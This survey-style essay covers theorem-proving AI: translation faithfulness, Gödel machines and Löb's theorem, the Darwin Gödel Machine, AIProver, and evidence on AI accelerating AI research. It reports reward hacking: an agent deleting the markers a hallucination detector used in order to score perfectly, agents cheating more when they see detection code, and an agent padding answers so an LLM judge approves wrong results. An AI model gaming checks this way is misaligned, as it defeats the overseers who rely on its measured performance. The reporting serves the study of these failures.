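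One of the textbook statements was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. GPT-5.2 translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity, and the translation is false. The two judges gave the translation 10 and 6, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

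Research mathematics is harder to translate. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called ShadowBench, on which the best agent's translations compiled for 61.8% of the statements but matched the meaning for only 11.2%.

### Detecting an unfaithful statement

One way to test a translation is to try to prove and disprove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. A translation that doesn't require the set to be nonempty is false, because the empty set is a counterexample. One that says only that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x) is true but trivial, since x can equal y. A very short proof of a supposedly deep theorem therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the translation is wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes "silent correction", in which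 a model turns a false source statement into a true formal one. A successful proof would reveal this error only to someone who knew that the source was false.

If a trusted translation already exists, a program can try to prove that it and the new translation imply each other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs that their judges had accepted. The program proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided. Those 70 may still be equivalent, because failing to find a proof is very weak evidence that none exists.

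Language-model judges can grade any statement, but they make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' two judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations. Reviewers confirmed about 96% of the translations the judges accepted, but only 77–81% of the rejections they examined. People aren't a perfect standard either, since any two reviewers agreed on only 76–91% of the sample.

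A judge becomes less informative as the translator improves. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If m and f are both 10%, 79% of rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are when 1% are unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues saw this with the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The judge rejected 54 of their translations, but a further review by two language models classified only 4 of those as real errors. That review missed about one error in six in an earlier test, and Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers. Even so, the newest models are probably much more faithful than their 83.3% scores suggest. A translator trained on this judge's verdicts would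 mostly learn to avoid formulations that the judge fails to recognize.

More detailed judging may help. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 460 statements with 4,982 links between informal phrases and their formal counterparts. It tests whether a judge can use the surrounding definitions and conventions to find the phrase that changed. This is still difficult for current models.

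### How much of the exact reward survives

Outside formal mathematics and code, a model's reward usually comes from a less exact grader. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led a language-model judge to approve wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a small model on rewards from flawed graders while an exact grader scored the same outputs. With one of the flawed graders, the model's true score was lower than with exact rewards in every run, and significantly lower in most.

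A kernel can have exploitable faults too, but they are much rarer than a language-model judge's errors and easier to repair. Once developers fix a fault, they can recheck every stored proof and delete the ones that no longer pass. They have no comparable way to find all the bad answers a judge has approved.

A prover that works on trusted statements can rely almost entirely on the checker's verdict as a training signal, as long as a strict checker examines each accepted proof before the model trains on it. Even mistranslated statements do such a prover little harm in training. AlphaProof, for example, trained on many mistranslated problems without much harm.

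Lean's verdict is a much less trustworthy training signal when a model translates its own problems, because a reward based only on that verdict would favor easy statements over faithful ones. Jana and colleagues therefore added a check of the statement's meaning to their reward. A complete proof of the wrong theorem receives 0.30, an unfinished proof of the right one receives 0.50, and a complete proof of the right one receives at least 0.90. But their training compares each answer with a reference formalization, which exists only for mathematics that someone has already formalized. For new mathematics, a judge has to estimate whether the statement is faithful, so training on bad translations could make later ones worse, as Szegedy warned.

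## Could a system prove that a rewritten version of itself is better?

The self-training provers described so far change their weights or their stock of lemmas, but people write the programs that search and train. A system that rewrites those programs needs a way to tell whether each new version is better. It can require a proof that a change is an improvement before making it, or it can try the change and measure the result.

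### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with two parts. One works on the task and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The machine then works as follows:

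1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that build proofs. Their instructions only let them add an axiom, a valid inference or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so they can't write an invalid proof.
2. These programs can also write a candidate replacement, called *switchprog*, which may change anything in the software, including the proof searcher.
3. The machine checks whether the latest theorem has a particular form, the target theorem: at time t, the utility of running *switchprog* is greater than the utility of carrying on with the current program.
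4. If it does, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs *switchprog* at time t.

"Carrying on" includes searching for a better rewrite. Suppose a machine has 1,000 seconds left, solves one problem per second and needs 10 seconds for any rewrite. It has found a way to double its speed, but its axioms also imply that its proof searcher, if it keeps running, will find at second 100 a way to triple the original speed.

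| Choice now | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Carry on, then triple the speed at second 100 | 100 + 890 × 3 = 2,770 |
| Double the speed, but delete the proof searcher | 990 × 2 = 1,980 |
| Double the speed, keep the proof searcher, then triple at second 100 | 90 × 2 + 890 × 3 = 2,850 |

The second choice would nearly double the machine's current output, but the target theorem is false for it because continuing to search does better. The theorem is true only for the third choice. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that, if the axioms are consistent, running it now beats waiting for anything the current searcher might find later. A much better program may still exist, and the guarantee depends on the quality of the axioms and the utility function.

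### Why working systems don't wait for proofs

Some rewrites are easy to justify. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that earns the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but whose initial program begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it should skip the set-up. Similarly, if a rewrite takes almost no time and doubles the speed of a subroutine, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly.

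Finding less obvious proofs could take too long to be practical. The initial searcher gives each proof-building program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a particular program of 10 instructions gets about one part in 10^17 of the search time. Even if that program needed only a microsecond to produce its proof, the search would have to run for about 3,100 years. Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor, but the factor can be this large. The machine could speed up the searcher too, but it would first have to find a proof that the change was worthwhile.

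The axioms are a harder problem, because to prove that a new search program would help a language-model prover, someone would have to describe exactly how a network with billions of parameters behaves on theorems it has not yet seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial without restrictive assumptions about the system. Their example is a testing tool for a coding agent, which sounds useful but may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible version of Schmidhuber's idea existed before language-model agents, and the idea's main practical descendant, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the proofs with tests.

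Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a further limit. Any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic and that a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore a useful rewrite if the statement that the rewrite is useful is one of them. A related theorem makes it especially hard for a system to approve a successor that will also rely on proofs.

### Löb's theorem

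Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. T can express "T has a proof of P" as a statement about numbers, written □P. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states:

For any sentence P, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

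The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The extended theory then proves that T has no proof of P, which is equivalent to the extended theory's own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the extended theory must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding "not P" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

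### The obstacle to trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how this theorem stands in the way of a system that wants to replace itself. Suppose the system takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule and will find proofs the original could not. Before switching, the original tries to prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe:

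1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe. The original can establish this by analyzing the successor's code.
2. So if the successor takes action b, then □(b is safe).
3. To conclude that b is safe, the original needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement in step 3 only if T already proves that b is safe.

The original would therefore have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take is safe. That defeats the purpose of building a successor that can evaluate actions the original never analyzed. The successor's logic is exactly as reliable as the original's, but the original can't use this fact in a proof.

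A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty with the third choice in the table, which keeps a proof searcher running. To show that this choice is best, the machine may have to reason about later rewrites that it will accept because it has proved their value. Löb's theorem suggests that such proofs will be scarce for the most interesting rewrites. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's optimality result, which covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof.

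There are several ways round the obstacle, each with a cost.

**Each successor can use a weaker logic.** A theory can prove that a suitably weaker one is reliable. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₁₀. A system that reasons in T₁₀ can trust a successor that reasons in T₉, which can trust one that reasons in T₈. After ten replacements, the system reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions in which the sequence never runs out, but these rely on axioms that look contrived.

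The original system can stay in charge by checking a proof for each action its successor proposes. This may be practical, because checking a proof usually takes much less computation than finding one. But the original checker has to stay in place permanently, and every proof must be detailed enough for it to check.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to systems that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such systems would preserve their goals and standards through successive rewrites, but the paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* prefers this approach because its solutions look much less suspicious than those based on Löb's theorem. However, an agent that considers its successor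 probably trustworthy has less assurance than one with a proof.

### Milawa, a prover that replaced its own checker

A prover has already replaced its own checker based on a proof. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) presents Milawa, which starts with a small proof checker, A, that accepts only very simple steps. Proofs in such small steps can be enormous, so Davis wrote a series of more powerful checkers, B, C and so on, each of which accepts larger steps. The last is a full theorem prover that can calculate, rewrite expressions and search for proofs.

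According to Milawa's website, checker A checks a proof that checker B accepts only formulas that A could accept, and B can then replace A. B checks a similar proof about C, and so on. The final prover found these proofs and wrote them out in a form that the simpler checkers could verify. The whole set contains about 13,000 theorems and takes up 8 gigabytes.

What Milawa proves about a new checker B is

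for every formula P, if B accepts P, then □P,

where □P now means that A's logic has a proof of P. For example, B might accept a long calculation as one step. The theorem guarantees that someone could expand this step into a proof that A would accept, given enough time and memory. Moore, in *Milawa*, emphasizes that nobody has to produce the expanded proof, because Davis's theorem shows that it exists.

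This claim avoids Löb's obstacle because its conclusion is only □P. In the earlier argument, the original could also prove that its successor acted only when a proof existed. It got stuck at step 3, where it tried to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". Milawa never makes that inference inside its logic. Its users already accept whatever A's logic proves, and the theorem shows that B will add nothing new. They must trust A when it proves that a proof exists, but anyone who relies on A as a proof checker already trusts it that far.

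The safe-action system could likewise prove that its successor will act only when T proves an action safe, and then switch without proving that those actions really are safe. This preserves the original's standard of evidence, including any mistake in its axioms, but does not show that the standard is good enough.

Milawa can't prove that its original logic is sound, so Davis and Myreen proved it using another prover, HOL4, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015). They also proved that Milawa's 1,700-line kernel and the system running it implement that logic correctly, down to the machine code. Trusting Milawa still requires trusting HOL4 and the hardware.

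The theorem about B also doesn't show that B is better, because a checker that rejected every formula would satisfy it. Davis chose checkers that were meant to make proofs shorter, and in practice they did.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent's own code is software too, so a better coding agent might also be better at improving itself. The system repeats four steps:

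1. It selects an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent had only two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. After 80 rounds, the best agent could edit single passages instead of whole files, make several attempts at a task and choose among the results. The first agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and the best agent scored 50.0%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. In a separate run, the top score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

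In one comparison, the original agent made every modification, and progress soon slowed, so the improved agents were evidently better at making further improvements. In another, the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, and one bad change could hold back all later versions. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

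The changes also helped in settings where the system had not tested them. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the system rewrote only the code around the language model. The model and the rules for selecting agents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed during a run.

A test covers only a sample of tasks, so a system that picks the highest-scoring of many agents tends to pick one whose score is partly luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about the same on both. The best agent did improve on the original, but its score on the search tasks overstated the gain by nearly half.

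In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. The agent's code attached special markers to real tool calls, and the detector checked whether the model had copied a marker into its own text, which probably meant it was inventing a result. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, one agent deleted the code that added them. It earned a perfect score after two modifications because the detector found nothing, although the problem remained. Agents cheated more often when they could see the detection code.

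### Successors, and a version for Lean

The Darwin Gödel Machine's design assumes that an agent that is good at programming is also good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts its potential for self-improvement. Their system instead evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Another successor, Hyperagents, puts the code that makes modifications in the same editable program as the code that solves tasks, so the system can change how it modifies itself.

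*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to theorem proving. The first agent made one attempt at a proof and could not repair it. Later agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and procedures, but not the program that ran Lean and kept the scores. That program rechecked every proof, rejected `sorry` and ran the agent's code in a separate process, so deleting a marker would not have earned a point.

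The test problems also became harder as the agents improved. Once the best agent solved more than 30% of the current set, the system could remove problems that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced them with harder ones only if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the problems at that level.

After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of the miniF2F test problems, which it had not seen during the search. The first agent had solved 12.7%, and an agent from the second generation already solved 38.9%, so most of the improvement came early. The best agent from a run with a fixed problem set solved 32.0%, but this comparison somewhat favors the changing problem set, because Li and colleagues tested eight evolved agents from the changing-set run and only two from the fixed-set run. They also cite a hand-designed system, Goedel-Architect, that solved 99.2% of miniF2F.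 Their experiment shows that a system can discover a better way to use Lean, but not that it can match systems designed by experts.

### AIProver: training the model and rewriting the harness

The systems above keep the language model fixed. AIProver, from October 2026, changes both the model and its harness. It translates mathematical theorems and their proofs into Lean, starting from Leanstral-1.5, an open model with 119 billion parameters. Jana and colleagues alternate between two stages:

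1. With the model fixed, a coding agent rewrites the harness. It can see every earlier version, including the rejected ones, along with their scores and error reports. The search keeps the version with the highest average reward on 300 training problems.
2. With the new harness fixed, reinforcement learning trains the model to work within it.

After each round, the system tests the new pair on 500 other problems. If the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, has not risen by at least 0.024, the system goes back to the previous pair.

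The required margin of 0.024 is small. Jana and colleagues measured how much a harness's average reward varies by chance and found a standard error of the same size. If the 500-problem test is equally noisy, a change that made no difference would pass about a quarter of the time. A larger margin would block more useless changes, but also more small improvements.

The table shows results on 771 theorems for which the researchers knew of no public Lean version. Each system had four attempts per theorem. A translation counts as correct if the proof is complete and two language models judge that the statement has the right meaning.

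| Version | Compiled | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with its own tools | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| With a hand-built harness | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| With an evolved harness | 84.4% | 22.6% |
| With a trained model and evolved harness | 94.8% | 36.7% |

Rewriting the harness alone mostly helped the model produce code that Lean accepts. Correct translations increased more when the system also trained the model. These figures don't show whether alternating between the two works better than training the model in a fixed harness.

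AIProver was most effective as an assistant to a stronger system. Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 5, got 41.9% of translations correct alone and 79.8% with AIProver, at a cost of $1.55 per attempt for the combination. With the Numina-Lean-Agent harness instead, Claude Code got 72.5% correct at $2.03 per attempt.

The agent that rewrites AIProver's harness is also Claude Code with Opus 5, so AIProver isn't improving itself in the strict sense. AIProver's own model never edits the harness, so its progress doesn't make the next edit any better. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a strong model designs tools for smaller ones and keeps a tool only if it raises their accuracy. The resulting tools for Rocq beat an existing set on success rate, cost and time with all four models tested. The versions adapted for Lean were faster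 and cheaper than an existing Lean toolset but solved fewer problems.

### What proof and testing each require

| System | What people must specify | What an accepted change guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | the hardware, code, environment and utility, all as axioms | higher expected utility than carrying on, if the axioms are true |
| Milawa | the original logic and the new checker's code | the new checker accepts nothing that the original logic can't prove |
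| Darwin Gödel Machine | programming tasks and a way to score them | the new agent can still edit code; its score estimates its ability |
| AIProver | theorems with correct Lean versions, and a reward | a higher measured reward on held-out problems, possibly by luck |

A proof covers every case its statement describes, including untested ones, but someone has to define exactly what is to be proved. This is possible for a proof checker, which has to follow a fixed logic, but much harder for "a better theorem prover". Testing needs only a sample of problems and a score. However, the result may not hold for other problems, and an agent may find a way to raise the score without doing the task.

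A prover can combine testing and proof. Apart from rare kernel faults, its checker still rejects false theorems after a bad change to the search program, so the prover can test risky changes to that program and require proofs only for changes to the checker.

Smaller improvements take more testing to detect. Suppose two versions of a prover each solve about half of the problems they attempt. If they attempt separate random samples, each needs about 200 problems for a difference of 10 percentage points to equal two standard errors, and about 20,000 for a difference of one point. Running both versions on the same problems can reduce these numbers, but a system that improves in many small steps may still use much of its computing power to find out which steps helped.

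## Does skill at proving theorems speed up AI research and other reasoning?

Most of the improvements described so far stayed within theorem proving. For them to speed up AI in general, as Good's argument assumed, training on proofs would have to improve a model's reasoning about other subjects, and better reasoning would then have to speed up AI research. The evidence for the first effect comes mostly from training experiments on open models, and the evidence for the second comes from AI companies' records of their own progress.

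### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took more than 20 open-weight models that did well on mathematics benchmarks and tested them on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their Transferability Index divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. If training raises a model's mathematics score by 40% and its programming score by 10%, the index for programming is 25%. Gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks in only some of the models.

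The training method seems to explain much of the difference. In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning generally improved its performance in other areas too, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks. Expert iteration falls between the two methods, because the model imitates proofs it wrote itself.

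Transfer also depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on 92,000 problems from six areas. Training in other areas easily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables improved substantially only when the model trained on them directly. Mathematical training may therefore help most with subjects the model already knows well, such as programming, which is a large part of AI research.

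### Proofs and programs

Formal proofs have a closer connection to programming than informal ones do. The theorem `chain` has the proof term `h3 (h2 h1)`. If P, Q and R are types of data instead of propositions, the same term is a program:

```
def convert (P Q R : Type)
    (h1 : P) (h2 : P → Q) (h3 : Q → R) : R :=
  h3 (h2 h1)
```

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition corresponds to a type, a proof of it to a program of that type, and a proof that P implies Q to a function from P to Q. For example, if h1 proves P, h2 proves that P implies Q, and h3 proves that Q implies R, then h3 (h2 h1) proves R. The same expression can be an ordinary program. If h1 is the text "4 July 2026", h2 turns text into a date, and h3 finds the day of the week for a date, it returns Saturday. Lean uses one language for proofs and programs, so a prover can also prove that a program does what its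 specification requires.

The specification still has to be right. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A kernel can't detect that this requirement is missing, just as it can't detect an unfaithful translation of a theorem.

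Verifying software used to take enormous effort. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, matched its specification. The Isabelle proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. It assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

By comparison, Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. Lines from the two projects aren't equivalent, and the agents had a human proof to follow. But if similar systems work as well on software, the main difficulty will be deciding what to prove rather than writing the proof. Better provers would then be useful for verifying software even if they never helped with any other kind of reasoning.

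### Does formal training add anything to informal mathematics?

One possible advantage of formal training is that it rewards correct reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce that method, whereas Lean would reject a proof that relied on it. Formal training can also use problems that ask for a proof and have no short answer to check.

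Much of what a prover learns is specific to Lean, such as the names of Mathlib lemmas and the hints that `nlinarith` needs. The models in Huan and colleagues' study trained on informal mathematics, so the results don't show whether formal training transfers better. A direct test would train two copies of one model with equal computing power, one on formal proofs and one on informal problems, and compare them on unrelated tasks.

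The clearest transfer so far has been from general training to theorem proving. General training made GPT-f a better prover and let Gemini prove theorems in Lean without specialized training. These results don't show that training on proofs helps with other tasks.

### What OpenAI's loss curve measures

The most discussed recent evidence of faster AI progress concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

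loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text it had not trained on. A lower loss means better prediction. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's losses and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts them into a typical probability for the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms and a loss averaged over tokens.

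| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the data two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

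The exact ratio is uncertain, ranging from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It is large partly because the earlier rate was low. If the loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before 2026, the same recent progress would be a threefold acceleration. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. It adds that the test set, taken from OpenAI's own code, is small, and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

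Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest gains in reasoning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Techkoll reports that two indexes of general capability, from METR and the research group Epoch, show no corresponding break in trend. METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and using them better could improve benchmark scores even when loss barely changes.

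### Did AI cause the faster progress?

OpenAI has said that Codex, its coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. It also reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents could complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). Neither statement shows how much of the drop in loss came from AI.

The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. The trend broke in February, and the models released around then must have been trained earlier, when OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks lasting a few hours. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, with much more computing power. This would produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden fall,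 as in the data. AI could still have contributed more to the later models. To find out, OpenAI would need to identify which changes lowered the loss and how much its agents contributed to each.

METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for this kind of evidence, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

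Outsiders can't fully assess the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic's speedup may also have another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist asks why both speedups shouldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic.

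### Why a small speed-up can require a lot of AI labor

If AI did double Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, and in this argument AI labor speeds up only the methods. Let c be the usual growth rate of compute and m the usual growth rate from methods. For total progress to become a times as fast while c stays the same, progress in methods must become

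a + (a − 1) × c/m

times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a simple economic model, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra experiments requires nine times as much labor. The table applies this to METR's estimates, with c between half of m and equal to m, and assumes that AI labor caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labor needed |
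|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3–1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 2.0 | 2.5–3.0 | 6–9 times |
| 2.9 | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 times |

Cotra settles on about 10 times, because good ideas become harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic staff informally estimated 12. But the table shows how much depends on an uncertain measurement, since the range from 1.1 to 2.9 includes both AI that is a useful assistant and AI that transforms a laboratory.

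For the acceleration to continue, each gain in ability would also have to lead to at least as large a gain in the next round. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps: better models provide more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the METR report rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would prevent any large speed-up. The report doesn't rule out such a shortage later, when labor has grown much faster than the compute available to test ideas.

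### Patel's argument from mathematics

In none of this evidence do researchers separate skill at theorem proving from skill at programming or general reasoning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the connection by analogy. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues as follows:

1. AI went from failing at school competitions to solving major open problems in about two years.
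2. It succeeds mainly on well-defined problems, by trying many approaches persistently and connecting ideas from different fields.
3. Much of AI research consists of finding recipes that work, and doesn't need new theory.
4. AI should therefore advance AI research at least as dramatically as it has advanced mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers knew about attention, its central mechanism, before the transformer paper appeared in 2017. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

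The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved famous problems without that ability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came a week after Patel's essay, strengthens this reply, although a mathematician set the direction of that work.

Many mathematicians share Ord's concern about what proofs leave out. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The mathematician Bessis (2026) gives a personal example in *The fall of the theorem economy*. One of the results Bessis values most has a proof of only a few pages once the right preliminaries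 are in place, but counting solved problems would give little credit for working out those preliminaries.

Patel uses the same distinction to support the forecast. Mathematicians want understanding, but an AI company can use a training method that nobody understands, as long as it works. This is a good reason to expect AI to help with research even if it never develops deep theories. But understanding also has practical value. If nobody knows why a method works on a small model, researchers may have to train a large one to find out whether it works there too.

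### A proof compared with an experiment

AI research also gives slower and less certain feedback than a proof checker. In one small experiment, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with methods and data from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model. The largest of these runs would take about seven hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed.

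| | Checking a proof | A small training experiment | A leading company's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | usually seconds on one processor | about 7 hours on one H100 | thousands of chips or more |
| Delay | usually seconds | hours | 3–4 months, by outside estimates |
| Noise | none, apart from software faults | varies with the random seed | too expensive to repeat often |
| What success shows | the theorem follows from the axioms | the change helped at this size, on these tests | the complete recipe works |

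Small improvements take many runs to detect because results vary randomly, as they do in tests of a rewritten prover. If two training methods differ by half the standard deviation between runs, researchers would need 32 runs of each for the difference to equal two standard errors. At seven chip-hours per run, that comes to about 450 chip-hours. A prover can check thousands of proofs in less computing time, and it doesn't have to repeat any check to rule out luck.

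Experiments do have an advantage over proof attempts in that the measured result of a training run can show a slight improvement, whereas a failed proof attempt often gives no indication of whether it came close. Researchers can build on small gains even if no single change is a breakthrough.

Patel and Han also found that most of the gains from 2019 to 2025 came from better data. At the largest scale they tested, data improvements made training 12.0 times as efficient, and improvements to the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their study was small and used only public methods, so companies' experience may differ. But it suggests that much of AI research consists of collecting, filtering and testing data, which has little in common with proving theorems.

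Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics in that a computer can check the work. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster, a computer can time the new version and compare its results with the original's. A prover might also prove that the two programs always give the same results, though rounding errors can make exact equality too strict a requirement. Other decisions are harder to check, such as which experiment to run next or whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

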